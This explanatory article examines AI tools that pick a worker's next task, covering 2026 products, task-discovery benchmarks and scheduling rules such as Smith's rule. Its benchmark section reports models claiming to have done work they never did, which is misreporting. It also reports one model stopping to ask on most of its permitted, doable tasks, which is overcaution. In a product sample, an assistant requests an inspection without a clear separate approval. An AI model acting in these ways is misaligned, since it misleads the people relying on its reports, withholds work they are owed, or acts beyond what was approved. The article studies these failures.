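# AI Tools That Choose a Knowledge Worker's Next Task: What They Must Do and How They Can Fail

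## What is a "next action" tool?

A next-action tool is an AI assistant that picks a user's next task from their work queue and acts on it. The work queue is everything the user currently has to do, whether it is on a list or only mentioned in an email thread, chat message or calendar invitation. These tools are a type of proactive agent, an AI system that starts tasks nobody specifically asked it to do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta launched products of this kind in the autumn of 2026.

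Suppose Dana, a product manager, starts work at 9:00 with three tasks. A colleague's design needs her approval, which would take half an hour and has no deadline, but three people are waiting for it. She also has to answer a customer's question about a contract by noon, which will take an hour, and write a report by 17:00, which will take four. The tasks add up to five and a half hours of her eight-hour day, so she can finish them all on time if she starts the customer's answer by 11:00 and the report by 13:00. What should she do first?

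Older software helps with parts of this. A to-do app sorts the tasks Dana has typed in, so any she forgot are missing. If it sorts by due date, the design approval goes to the bottom because it has no date. A calendar scheduler uses tasks' durations and deadlines to fit them into free slots. Dana's three tasks can be done in six orders, three of which meet both deadlines, but durations and deadlines alone give the scheduler no basis for choosing among those three.

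Other agents carry out a task once somebody assigns it. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work can spend hours on a complex assignment, as Keverenge (2026) notes in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. Dana could tell it to draft the report, and it might do that well, but she would already have chosen her next task, which is what a next-action tool is meant to do. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Fidji Simo writes about OpenAI's plans and says that "most agents still need to be told what to do." The distinction is blurry in practice because the new products also accept assignments. "Next-action tool" is probably best read as the name of a job that software can do, and one app may do several.

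### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "next action" comes from David Allen's *Getting Things Done* (2001), a popular book on personal productivity. Allen tells readers to write down every open commitment and identify the next physical, visible step for each. For "Write the report", which is too broad to be a single step, the next action might be "Open last quarter's sales file". To choose among these steps, readers first consider where they are and what tools they have, then how much time and energy they have, and finally which step matters most.

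Allen uses "next action" differently from the software. In his system every project has its own next action, so Dana has three at 9:00, while a next-action tool has to choose one. The tool also does the collecting and sorting, which Allen left to the reader.

Researchers at SRI International, a research institute in California, worked on automating some of this well before large language models existed. *The Design of a Proactive Personal Agent for Task Management* (Yorke-Smith, Saadati and colleagues, 2012) describes an agent that ran on a desktop computer and had an extra layer of reasoning on top of its ordinary task-handling. This layer identified actions that might help the user and determined when it was appropriate to perform them. It was based on a theory of what users want and a model of what counts as helpful, which the team condensed into "assistance patterns" that the agent could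 apply to its beliefs about the user's activities and the state of the world.

The SRI group also listed the properties that proactive help should have. Help should be valuable in the user's opinion, pertinent to the situation, and within the agent's competence. It should be unobtrusive, transparent, and under the user's control. The agent should defer to the user, anticipate needs, and act safely, by which the group meant keeping bad consequences small. The list has aged well as a specification, but it has no rule for trading one property against another, and some of them conflict. For example, an agent that anticipates Dana's needs all morning will have trouble staying unobtrusive.

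### The loop, and how errors travel through it

A next-action tool runs in a loop through the day. It reads its sources, finds the tasks in them, estimates each task's value, duration and deadline, chooses one, acts on it or asks about it, and learns from the result. Each step relies on what the previous step passed along, so a mistake in an early step can affect all the later ones.

The tool's later steps depend on what it has read. If the customer's question arrived in a chat app that Dana never connected, good judgement in those steps can't recover it. The tool can also read a message too late. Shao (2026) reports in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* that Claude Duet, Anthropic's product, checks connected accounts every few hours because continual checking would use up subscribers' usage limits much faster. If it checks at 9:00 and noon, it won't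 find a question that arrives at 9:05 until noon, even if the answer takes an hour to prepare and is due at noon.

The next job is task discovery, which means working out from messages and records which tasks the user owes. A line such as "we need this settled before our noon call" contains a task and a deadline without labelling either, and Dana may or may not be the person who has to settle it. The tool can raise a task the user does not owe (a false alarm) or fail to raise one the user does owe (a miss), and researchers have begun to measure how often models do each. A miss is harder to notice, because Dana can see and dismiss a false alarm, but a missed task is absent from the list that the rest of the loop ranks. The top item may then look sensible to everyone, including Dana if she has also forgotten the customer.

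The tool next makes estimates, and a wrong duration can do as much damage as a wrong deadline. If it estimates that the report will take two hours when it will take four, the latest safe start appears to be 15:00 instead of 13:00, and the tool treats the time after lunch as available for other tasks. Dana then starts writing at 15:00 and finishes at 19:00, two hours late. Value is harder to estimate than duration or deadline because messages often include a deadline but seldom say what a task is worth. For example, a request for Dana to approve the design may not mention that three people are stuck until it is approved.

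A tool can choose the wrong task even when all its estimates are right. If it always chose the task with the nearest deadline, it would give Dana the contract question at 9:00, the report at 10:00 and the approval at 14:00. She would meet both deadlines, but three colleagues would wait until 14:30 for an approval that takes her half an hour. Whether that order is a mistake depends on how much the wait disrupts their work.

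After choosing a task, the tool must determine how much of it to do without the person, which is its intervention depth. For the contract question, it could find the relevant clause (prepare), tell Dana to answer now (suggest), or write to the customer itself (execute). The harm from a bad choice depends on the depth. An unneeded clause on Dana's screen wastes a few seconds, while a wrong answer sent to the customer may be impossible to take back. Asking first can cause delay, though. If Dana does not see the tool's question until 11:15, she has 45 minutes left for an hour's work. Acting also changes the sources the tool reads. Once a reply has gone out, the thread looks answered, so on its next pass the tool may treat the matter as closed even if the reply was wrong.

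In the last step, the tool learns, mostly from whether the user accepts, edits or ignores its suggestions. This evidence is weak. Dana may ignore a good suggestion because she is in a meeting, or accept a poor one because it was convenient. In both cases the tool can learn the wrong thing and use it in later estimates. Missed tasks are even harder to learn from, because nobody can accept or reject a suggestion that never appeared. Unless Dana tells the tool about the customer it overlooked, or the customer writes again, the tool gets no sign that anything went wrong.

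As an illustration, if each of the first five steps came out right 95 times in 100, independently of the others, the whole pass would come out right about 77 times in 100. This overstates the risk of a bad choice in one way, because many errors don't change which task the tool chooses. For example, if the tool wrongly estimates that Dana's report will take five hours, all three tasks still fit. It also understates the risk, because it treats every pass as a fresh start, when a wrong lesson the tool learned on Monday is still there on Tuesday.

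A language model can also find, estimate and choose in a single pass and write out only the item it picked. Dana then sees "start on the report" and cannot tell whether the tool considered the customer's question and ranked it second, misread the deadline, or never found the message.

### What was on sale in late 2026

Meta was the first of the three to launch, releasing Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Muse runs on a dedicated virtual computer in Meta's cloud, and users talk to it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Users choose which apps it connects to and how much it may do in each. For example, they decide whether it can only read email or also send it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse*. It can also use health information as a source, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*.

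Muse makes suggestions without being asked, based on its memory of the user. Meta's examples are domestic, such as turning a saved recipe video into a grocery list. Once a user shares a goal, Muse also draws up a plan and keeps working on it after the app is closed. It checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and it keeps an audit trail of what it has done and what it plans to do. A second program, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet and asks the user for permission when needed. Much of this starts from a user's goal or command, so Muse is closer than the other two products to an agent that is given a task. It is also the only one of the three with published user numbers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse in about six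 weeks, and that about a quarter used it on any given day, Shao reports.

OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots. Its launch page, *Introducing dots*, calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything." Each dot runs on a separate cloud computer with a browser, and OpenAI's plugins link it to over 4,000 apps. Users can reach it through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. The dot watches ongoing work and suggests or completes next steps. In an OpenAI demonstration described by Keverenge, a dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and offers two delivery options with prices. When the user picks one, the dot brings up the order and waits for approval before placing it. The Japanese edition of the launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), also says that dots keep learning from feedback and pick up the user's preferences and standards.

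A dot uses read-only tools for background research it starts by itself. Keverenge reports that users can write Custom Rules that block particular actions or require approval for them, and that sensitive jobs such as changing a password are always left to the user. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts.

OpenAI quickly widened access to dots, which at launch were open to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in most markets and to some business customers. On 2 December it extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, and across plans to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes an example in which a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user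 approves. The example covers most of the loop, and the user is involved only near the end.

Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that the December release also let Plus users in the US approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT, and added a view for monitoring, stopping or redirecting background work. OpenAI describes dots as already on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, but Ortiz says the default starts after a free trial that ends on 13 January, a difference that matters to employers.

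Claude Duet is the closest of the three to a tool for Dana. Anthropic opened it on 21 October as a research preview, with a waitlist, for paying individual subscribers in the US. It is meant for professionals and small business owners. Each morning it sends a short brief on the most important items across the user's connected apps. For the rest of the day it continues monitoring and writes only when something needs attention. According to *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), Anthropic built it to judge which matters need the user, which "can wait", and when to ask before acting. An automated classifier also checks its actions to stop it from taking steps the user did not ask for.

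A sample conversation on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Duet*, shows the sorting more clearly. The morning brief for an imaginary café company has five items: a job candidate's other offer expires at 18:00, a client wants new terms on a $410,000 renewal, a health permit requires a $640 fee, investors are due on Thursday, and 27 delivery orders went wrong over the weekend. The permit comes from a 41-item checklist for opening a new shop, which Duet built from the company's last two openings. Duet counts 33 of those items as done or on track, is monitoring 7, and brings only the permit to the user.

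In this sample, Duet has filled in the permit form and waits for the user to approve the fee. It also drafts an email to an investor and asks before sending it. After the payment, however, it mentions that it has asked the county for an inspection on one of two dates, and the conversation shows no separate approval for that request. Approving the permit may have covered it, but Anthropic promises that Duet checks with the user before acting on their behalf, and requesting an inspection seems to be such an action. How far an approval extends is open to interpretation, and here the software made that decision.

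The sample also shows that these products are far from naming a single task. The user gets five items in an order that Duet does not explain, and still has to decide where to begin. Duet also chose some tasks to do itself, such as rebuilding the investors' slides before six in the morning. Choosing Dana's next task is a separate decision from choosing the tool's, and a product can be good at one and poor at the other.

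Nearly all of this comes from the companies selling the products, and the sample conversation is advertising. Early reviewers liked the tools. Ortiz, who calls herself one of the biggest sceptics of such agents, set up a dot and began getting unprompted observations that "honestly amazed" her. The investor and blogger M.G. Siegler, in *Profoundly Proactive* (2026), describes assistants that remind him to reply by a deadline stated in a message, or find old emails relevant to a question in a thread. These reviews describe useful things the tools raised, but a reviewer may not know what the tools failed to raise.

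The approval rules have the same gap. All three companies require a person to approve spending money and sending email, where a wrong action does visible harm, but none describes an approval step for leaving something out. If Duet files the customer's contract question under "can wait", Dana gets no request to confirm that, and the noon deadline passes without the tool having done anything that needed her permission.

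## Can it find the work the user owes?

A next-action tool has to find Dana's three tasks itself. The design approval might be requested in a comment in a shared file, the customer's question might be in the fourth paragraph of a long email, and the report might be mentioned in one line of last week's minutes. The same mailboxes and channels also hold requests she has already answered, requests meant for colleagues, and announcements that require no action.

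Microsoft's usage data from its office software, through February 2025, show that the average worker received 117 emails and 153 chat messages a day. If Dana's three tasks are in three of those 270 messages, a tool that finds all three but wrongly flags one in a hundred of the rest will add nearly three false alarms a day, making almost half its list wrong.

Her to-do list would help less than one might expect, because people put little of their work in lists. In *What a To-Do*, a 2004 study at the Palo Alto Research Center, Bellotti, Dalal and colleagues asked eight office and research staff to show every place they kept things to do. The staff had about 74 active to-dos each, in about 11 places. Email held 36% of them, and only 14% were in a list of any kind. These shares must have changed since 2004, when some of the staff carried paper planners.

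A list is also a poor record of what its owner still owes. *How do people plan digitally* (Halder, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) followed 24,265 tasks that 957 new users entered in a planner app over six weeks. Users marked about half of the tasks complete. They abandoned about a third, neither completing them nor moving them to another day, and the rest were still open when the study ended. The logs can't show whether an abandoned task had stopped mattering or the user had done it without ticking it off. The users were volunteers planning their daily lives, and office workers might behave differently, but a tool that treated every unticked task as owed would raise many that no longer need doing.

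So the tool has to read the messages, and even people disagree about which ones contain requests or commitments. Lampert, Dale and Paris, in *Requests and Commitments in Email are More Complex Than You Think* (2008), had three people label requests and commitments in sentences from the emails of the energy company Enron. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when labellers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. With simple instructions, kappa was 0.78 for requests and only 0.54 for commitments. More detailed instructions raised the figures to 0.80 and 0.74.

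Some ordinary emails are hard to classify. "Let me know if you have any questions" is usually politeness, but occasionally it is a real request for comments. An instruction to leave by the nearest exit in a fire is phrased as a request but doesn't belong on a task list. An email reporting that someone else wants something done may or may not oblige the reader to do it. Lampert and colleagues concluded that some of these judgments are subjective and that software would have to adapt to each user and the people they write to. If so, no tool can score perfectly on real email, because there is no single correct list to score it against.

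### Precision and recall

Researchers use precision and recall to measure how well a tool finds the tasks a user owes. Precision is the share of tasks on the tool's list that the user owes, so false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of tasks the user owes that appear on the list, so missed tasks lower it.

Suppose the tool gives Dana four tasks: the design approval, the report, a budget question she answered yesterday, and a request meant for a colleague. She still owes two of the four, so precision is 50%. She owes three tasks in total and the tool found two, so recall is 67%. It missed the customer's question, which has the earliest deadline, but neither number reflects how soon a task is due.

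A tool could get perfect recall by listing every message, but its precision would be too low to be useful. Listing only the task it was surest of would usually give perfect precision but low recall. Researchers therefore often report F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and is low if either number is low. Dana's list has an F1 of 0.57.

F1 weights precision and recall equally, but they are seldom equally important to a user. Lampert and colleagues favoured recall because they suspected that a missed task causes more trouble than a mistaken one. But they had in mind software that highlights requests while the user reads a message, where a mistake wastes only a glance. A next-action tool may act on its mistake, for example by sending a customer a second and slightly different answer.

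### A simulated company with 120 tasks

*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test of discovery with 1,000 cases, each hiding one problem, such as an overdue deliverable, among about 80 invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The model has to find the relevant documents, name the problem, and pick the right remedy from about 25 possible actions. GPT-5 was the best at finding the documents, with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.59. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 tied for the best score, 0.40, on choosing the remedy and filling in its details. The model doesn't carry out the remedy, and another language model grades part of the answer.

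*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026), from a Microsoft team, removed both of those limits with AutoBuddy-Bench, a simulated company in which an agent has to find an employee's tasks and then do them. A generator first creates the staff, with their roles, accounts and projects, and then six months of dated events, from March to September 2026. Some events require an employee to act, and code works out the correct result from the company's records and rules.

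In the team's example, three training runs of an AI model finish, and the lab lets staff compare runs only if they used the same data. Run B has the lowest error but used more data, so the right decision is to promote Run A, the best of the comparable runs. The generator then produces the mail, chats, calendars and files the employee would see on a given date, but leaves out the answer.

The test has 120 tasks belonging to 44 employees. Of these, 54 require the employee to write or update a document, and 49 involve business systems, such as closing the helpdesk tickets that meet a stated policy's criteria. The other 17 involve research decisions, failed computing jobs and headcount reports. Each trial covers one employee's workspace on one date. The team calls this an actor-day, and the test has 94 of them.

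The same agent, AutoBuddy, ran with 17 language models. In a read-only session, it identified the employee and their projects, searched the workspace, and listed the tasks the employee appeared to owe, citing the records behind each one. Each listed task that matched a real one got a fresh session in which the agent could send messages, edit files and change business records.

The grading uses no language model. A listed task counts as found if it cites the record that contains the request. Hidden labels on the other records show whether a wrongly listed task came from a request that had already been answered, a colleague's request or background material. To grade execution, a program compares the workspace before and after the session, so an agent gains very little by merely reporting success. An email counts only if it reached the right mailboxes. A business-system task passes only if every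 named record ends in the required state and no unrelated record has changed. Document tasks can earn partial credit, with half the marks given for containing the required facts.

The end-to-end score is the average execution score over all the tasks, with zero for any task the agent never found. It comes out very close to recall multiplied by execution. Each model had three runs, and these are the averages for the top seven models and the lowest:

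| Rank | Model | Precision | Recall | Execution | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.905 | 0.947 | 0.739 | 0.698 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.691 | 0.975 | 0.698 | 0.680 |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.947 | 0.970 | 0.676 | 0.654 |
| 4 | Grok 4.7 | 0.605 | 0.941 | 0.676 | 0.635 |
| 5 | GPT-5.5 | 0.938 | 0.922 | 0.686 | 0.631 |
| 6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.682 | 0.853 | 0.697 | 0.592 |
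| 7 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.904 | 0.989 | 0.548 | 0.541 |
| 17 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.321 | 0.503 | 0.471 | 0.234 |

The order of the top two models means little, since repeated runs of one model varied by about as much as the gap between them. Newer releases did not always do better. GPT-6.1 Sol finished behind GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna finished behind GPT-5.6 Luna. The set has no Google model.

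### From missing tasks to failing to finish them

Weak and strong models lose points at different stages. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 60 of the 120 tasks in an average run, and those misses accounted for 65% of the credit it lost. Most models in the middle of the table found the large majority of tasks but often did not do them. Five of them made the required kind of change, such as sending an email or updating a record, in only 72 to 78% of the tasks they found.

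The five strongest models missed only three to nine tasks per run. Most of the credit they lost was for failures while doing the work: they produced wrong or incomplete content, stopped to ask, or acted on the wrong target. They scored lowest on business-system tasks, earning about half the available credit per task, compared with roughly 70% on document tasks.

Chen and colleagues conclude that finding work and finishing it are distinct capabilities. Across the 17 models, precision correlated only weakly with execution (0.27), which supports their conclusion. But recall correlated more strongly (0.65), so models that found more tasks also tended to execute them better. With only 17 models, neither correlation is very certain.

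An error in discovery can also carry into execution even when the task counts as found. In one case, a colleague asked in a chat which computing jobs had failed and why, and added that she had still received nothing by email. GPT-5.6 Sol found the task, but its summary left out the words "by email". The later session worked from that summary and identified both failed jobs with the right reasons and exit codes, but sent them in the chat and scored zero. Claude Opus 5.5 emailed the same facts and got full marks.

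### What the errors were

Across all 51 runs, the models raised 1,663 false alarms. Of these, 60% were requests that somebody had dealt with on a previous day, 28% were jobs that somebody had asked a colleague to do, and 13% were based on background material that contained no request. The models rarely invented records; 99.6% of those they cited existed in the employee's workspace.

Mistaking colleagues' work for the user's was mainly a weakness of small models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini together produced more than two-thirds of these false alarms. Some strong models also often treated finished work as still open. Grok 4.7 did this with 88% of the finished items it put on its lists, while GPT-5.6 Sol did it with 9% of those on its own lists and correctly recorded the rest as done.

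The agent failed to find a task 907 times, about 15% of its chances. In 732 of those cases it had listed something else for the same employee that day, so it had read the workspace but overlooked or misread one request. Such misses are the hardest to notice, since an empty list would at least make Dana suspicious.

The agents executed 4,943 of the tasks they had found and received full credit on 49.8%. They stopped to ask or reported that they were blocked in 17.9%, acted on the right target with wrong or incomplete content in 15.0%, and chose the wrong record, audience or channel in 10.2%. In 5.3%, they claimed to have done the work without making any change the grader could count. GPT-5.4 mini did this in more than a quarter of its executions. In one case, it found the employee's own reply, "Sent this over already", on an older closed thread, took this as proof that a new request was finished,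 and never opened the document it had to update.

GPT-6.1 Sol had the best recall of any model, missing one or two tasks per run, but it ranked seventh because it stopped to ask in 41% of its executions, compared with 7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Stopping accounted for 71% of the credit GPT-6.1 Sol lost, and recovering half of that credit would have put it level with the leader.

Stopping to ask was nearly always a fault in this test, though in general that depends on how much harm a wrong action would do. The simulated company authorises every write in advance, and each task gets one session, so an unanswered question ends the attempt. The tasks were also doable. On three tasks that asked for a summary of a risk ledger, GPT-6.1 Sol requested more material every time, while Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in all nine of its attempts. In a real office, GPT-6.1 Sol might get its answer in a minute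 and finish the job, so its seventh place probably understates how useful it would be there.

### How far the scores carry over

The recall of 0.989 comes from one simulated company, and several features of the study's design make discovery easier than it would be for Dana, so the result doesn't show that discovery is nearly solved.

The generator keeps a task only if the employee's workspace contains readable evidence of it. An automatic check confirms that each request states the details that determine the correct result, such as the recipients or the document to update, whereas real colleagues make vaguer requests. The benchmark also sets the period the agent searches, from the earliest event behind the day's tasks to the latest request, while a real tool has to determine how far back to look.

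The queues are also short. The 120 tasks are spread over 94 actor-days, each with at least one task, so at least 68 of those days have exactly one. There are no days when the correct list is empty and anything the tool raises is a false alarm.

False alarms also don't lower the end-to-end score, because the agent executes only the tasks that match real ones. Grok 4.7 came fourth while raising about 74 false alarms per run alongside the 113 tasks it found. On the job, nothing would filter out those 74 before the tool acted on them, and some people who already had an answer would get a second reply.

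The most important gap for a next-action tool is in the ranking. AutoBuddy scores tasks by urgency, impact and effort and orders the user's board accordingly, but the order doesn't affect the result because every matched task gets its own session. A model could put the least valuable task first every time and get the same result, so measuring how well it chooses requires other tests.

A second benchmark from late 2026 suggests how much harder it is to find outstanding work when the records are more scattered. Ding, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows*, wrote 1,573 questions about 30 simulated projects whose history is spread across chats, meetings, documents and code changes. One group of questions asks what is still unresolved on a given date, including promises not yet kept.

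GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest discovery F1 in AutoBuddy-Bench (0.958), scored an F1 of 21.6 out of 100 on these questions when it had to search for the evidence. It scored 50.2 with the whole project history in its prompt, and 67.2 with all the relevant items and nothing else. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the evidence, but a good part remained without that step. Adding Graphiti, a memory system designed to track changing facts, lowered the score to 10.2, apparently because its stored facts had lost the particular statements that the answers had to name.

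The two benchmarks measure different things, so 0.958 and 21.6 are not directly comparable. The gap probably arises because AutoBuddy-Bench mostly requires finding a request made to one person, while Ding and colleagues require finding every open promise in a project. A promise is often made in one system and fulfilled in another. In their example, Hannah promises a piece of work in a chat and later delivers it as a code change. Emma was in the chat but had no part in the code change, so nothing she is known to have seen shows that Hannah kept the promise. A tool that can read only Emma's accounts would also miss the delivery, and might well suggest that she chase Hannah for finished work.

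### What no record shows

Some tasks never reach a screen. Bellotti and colleagues interviewed seven busy professionals, most of them managers, every week and tracked 287 of their to-dos. For 34 of these, about 12%, the person made no reminder and relied on memory. Some of those tasks may still have left a record, such as an email. But if 12% of what a user owes left no trace, a tool that found 98.9% of the rest would find only about 87% of the total. Its measured recall would still be 0.989, because a benchmark can include only tasks that its makers know about.

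People finished 88% of these unwritten tasks within a week, compared with 68% of all to-dos, and some said they don't write down routine work because they do it out of habit. So if the tool has no record of an unwritten task, that may do little harm to the task itself and more to the others. Suppose Dana has promised a colleague in the corridor that she will help him from 13:00 to 14:00. The tool still plans as if she can start her four-hour report at 13:00, and if she follows its advice, she will finish the report an hour late.

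Many commitments begin in conversation. Researchers shadowing a charity's director of development saw her and her marketing manager create many tasks for themselves in a single meeting. A tool could extract such tasks from a transcript if someone recorded the meeting. Otherwise, it may not even detect that the meeting happened. Microsoft found that 57% of meetings were ad hoc calls with no calendar invitation, although that figure covers only the fifth of users who had the most meetings.

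Even a written reminder may contain too little to act on. One person in the pilot had a note reading "Joe the attorney" and thought it meant sending Joe a message about a lawsuit, but could no longer remember what to ask. A tool can copy that note into Dana's queue, but the rest of the task is at best in someone's memory.

Tasks also end without a record. By the last interview, participants had left 16% of their to-dos undone for reasons the researchers considered good, such as a customer not wanting the product or a charity not qualifying for that round of funding. They had dropped only 3% for no good reason, though the true rate of neglect could be higher because there were only seven participants and they chose which tasks to discuss. Still, if the customer had declined the product by phone, a tool would find an open request with no reply and keep reminding the user about it.

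The same problem arises when a manager changes a deadline in conversation. If Dana's manager tells her over coffee that the report can wait until Monday, the email setting the deadline at 17:00 today is still in her inbox. The tool will cite that email accurately, but the deadline will be wrong. Asking a tool to show its sources is a sensible check against invented tasks, but it won't catch this error.

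A case in AutoBuddy-Bench comes close to this problem. On the same day, one colleague sent an employee two instructions about unsent invoices. The email said to send every invoice with a balance of at least 1,500, whatever its due date, and the chat message said to send those past their due date. GPT-6 Luna read these as conflicting rules, asked which one applied, sent no invoices, and scored zero on both. The benchmark treats the instructions as separate tasks, and the employee could have carried out both. But people do correct themselves by sending a new message in a different channel. In a real company, only the sender might know whether the later instruction added to the earlier one or replaced it.

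Some unrecorded work surfaces eventually. Bellotti and colleagues noticed that when someone failed to do a task that others were waiting for, a reminder or a demand soon arrived. The tool can read that message, but it comes late. If Dana's customer had asked the contract question by phone, the first written trace might be an email at 12:05 asking where the answer is.

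## What makes one task the right one to do next?

Even if the tool has found all three of Dana's tasks and read them correctly, it still has to rank them. A task can rank highly because it is urgent or because it is important, and the two are easy to confuse. Urgency is how soon a task loses value if nobody does it. Importance is how much Dana gains by doing the task, or loses by never doing it. A request for lunch orders by 10:00 is urgent but hardly matters. Next year's product plan matters a great deal, but Dana loses almost nothing by leaving it until tomorrow.

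A deadline is only one sign of urgency. The design approval has no due date, but every hour of delay holds up three people. The report is due at 17:00, but if a sales team will use it as soon as it arrives, it is more useful at 14:00 than at 16:00, although both are on time.

If Dana is going to finish everything, the order should depend on the cost of delay, which is the value lost for each hour a task stays unfinished. When the tasks don't all fit, importance determines which to drop. With only four hours left in the day, Dana could finish the report, or do the two short tasks and have two and a half hours to spare. To choose, she would need to know how much she loses by not delivering the report at all, which the hourly cost of delay doesn't measure. *Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020), an unfinished textbook, treats such choices as a knapsack problem, where the goal is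 to find the set of items with the highest total value among those that fit.

Dana has time for all three tasks, so she only has to decide their order. Suppose each hour of delay does 40 units of harm for the approval, 50 for the customer's question and 80 for the report, where a unit could be a dollar or anything else. Even if everyone concerned agrees on these numbers, Dana can't tell from them alone which task to do first.

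### Three rules for one queue

The simplest rule is earliest deadline first, which puts the customer's question first, then the report, then the approval. Ranking by largest cost of delay puts the report first, then the customer's question, then the approval. Smith's rule, which W. E. Smith published in 1956, divides each task's cost of delay by its duration and starts with the highest result. The approval scores 40 ÷ 0.5 = 80, the customer's question 50 ÷ 1 = 50, and the report 80 ÷ 4 = 20, so Dana does them in that order.

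The table compares the rules by total cost, adding up each task's hourly cost multiplied by the number of hours from 9:00 until it is finished. In Smith's order, Dana finishes the approval after half an hour (20), the customer's answer after an hour and a half (75) and the report after five and a half hours (440), for a total of 535. The table also shows how close she comes to missing a deadline and the largest cost of any single task.

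| Rule | Order | Total cost | Tightest deadline | Largest single cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's rule | Approval, customer, report | 535 | Met with 1.5 hours to spare | 440 |
| Earliest deadline first | Customer, report, approval | 670 | Met with 2 hours to spare | 400 |
| Largest cost of delay first | Report, customer, approval | 790 | Missed by 2 hours | 320 |

It is no coincidence that each rule does best in a different column. Lenstra and Shmoys prove that earliest deadline first always minimizes the worst lateness, so it meets every deadline if any order can. It also needs no durations or values, which helps a tool that can read deadlines in messages but has to guess the rest.

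The largest-cost-first rule keeps the largest single cost as low as possible. This follows from another result in Lenstra and Shmoys, which shows that this can be done by putting last the task that would cost the least there, then repeating with the remaining tasks. Finishing last would cost 220 for the approval, 275 for the customer's question and 440 for the report, so the approval goes last. The rule makes some sense if each cost falls on a different person and Dana doesn't want anyone to suffer too much. But the hourly costs don't account for the noon deadline, and the customer gets an answer at 14:00.

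Smith's rule gives the lowest total, which is the natural goal if one company bears all the costs. Any tool that labels a task "best" for Dana to do next is using one of these goals, whether or not its developers chose it deliberately.

### Why dividing by duration works

The proof that Smith's rule gives the lowest total works by swapping two neighbouring tasks. Take any order in which task A comes just before task B. A takes *p* hours and adds *a* to the total for each hour until it is finished, while B takes *q* hours and adds *b* for each hour until it is finished.

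If Dana swaps them, B finishes *p* hours earlier, which saves *b* × *p*, and A finishes *q* hours later, which loses *a* × *q*. No other task moves, because the pair takes the same total time. The swap therefore helps whenever *b* × *p* > *a* × *q*. Dividing both sides by *p* × *q* gives *b* ÷ *q* > *a* ÷ *p*, which means B, which was originally the later task, has the higher score under Smith's rule.

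Any order that breaks the rule has at least one neighbouring pair like this, so Dana can improve it by swapping the pair. Orders that follow the rule differ only in how they arrange tasks with equal scores. Swapping those tasks doesn't change the total cost, so all these orders cost the same, and no other order costs less.

Dana can turn the earliest-deadline order into the best order with two swaps. Moving the approval ahead of the report delays the report by half an hour, which adds 40 to the total, and finishes the approval four hours sooner, which subtracts 160. The total falls from 670 to 550. Then moving the approval ahead of the customer's question adds 25 and subtracts 40, which brings the total to 535.

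If an hour's delay does the same harm for every task, Smith's rule reduces to doing the shortest task first. If all tasks take equally long, it reduces to starting with the one whose delay does the most harm per hour. The common advice to clear small tasks before big ones is therefore sound when the tasks matter about equally, but it can be badly wrong otherwise.

### One missing fact

Now suppose no message mentions the three blocked colleagues. The tool treats the approval as a formality and rates its delay at 8 an hour instead of 40. The approval's score drops from 80 to 16, just below the report's 20, so the tool puts the approval last.

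The tool calculates that this order costs 494 and that starting with the approval would cost 519. The true cost of this order is 670, which is 135 more than Dana would have incurred if the tool had the missing fact. She would have trouble spotting the mistake because the arithmetic is right and she meets both deadlines.

The tool needed only a rough estimate. Any figure above 25 would have put the approval first, and anything between 10 and 25 would have put it second, which is only 15 worse than the best order. An error in a task's value does harm only when it changes the order of the tasks. For Dana's queue, a rough idea of who is waiting for what would help more than precise estimates of everything else.

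### Where the assumptions break

Smith's rule assumes that the harm from delaying a task grows steadily from the start of the day, but often it doesn't. The customer may not care whether the answer comes at 10:00 or 11:30, but care very much if it comes at 12:05. Smith's order met Dana's noon deadline only because there was time to spare. If the customer needed the answer by 10:00, the same order would deliver it at 10:30, so Dana should answer the customer first instead, for a total of 550.

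**Dependencies** can make a dull task more valuable than it looks. Suppose Dana has to read test results for half an hour before she can approve the design. Nobody is waiting for her to read them, so a tool that scores each task separately gives the reading a zero and puts it last, followed only by the approval. The total cost of delay in that order is 690. The remedy in Lenstra and Shmoys is to treat the pair as one task that takes an hour and costs 40 per hour of delay. Its score of 40 puts it between the customer's question and the report, and the total falls to 610.

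This merging gives the best order for chains of tasks and for some more complicated patterns. With dependencies in general, the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that always finds the best order quickly as the list grows. That probably matters less than it sounds for a personal queue, because ten tasks have about 3.6 million orders, which a computer can check one by one. Lenstra and Shmoys also mention programs that solved another NP-hard scheduling problem, in which tasks arrive at different times, for up to 10,000 tasks. If a tool ranks Dana's work badly, the cause is much more likely to be wrong numbers than too little computing power.

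**Uncertain durations** are harmless if Dana always finishes what she starts and only the total cost matters. The tool can then put average durations into Smith's rule and still get the lowest expected cost. But relying on averages can make her miss a deadline. Suppose the customer's question is equally likely to take 15 minutes or an hour and 45 minutes, for an average of an hour. Going by the average, Dana could start at 11:00 to answer by noon, but to be sure of finishing in time she has to start by 10:15.

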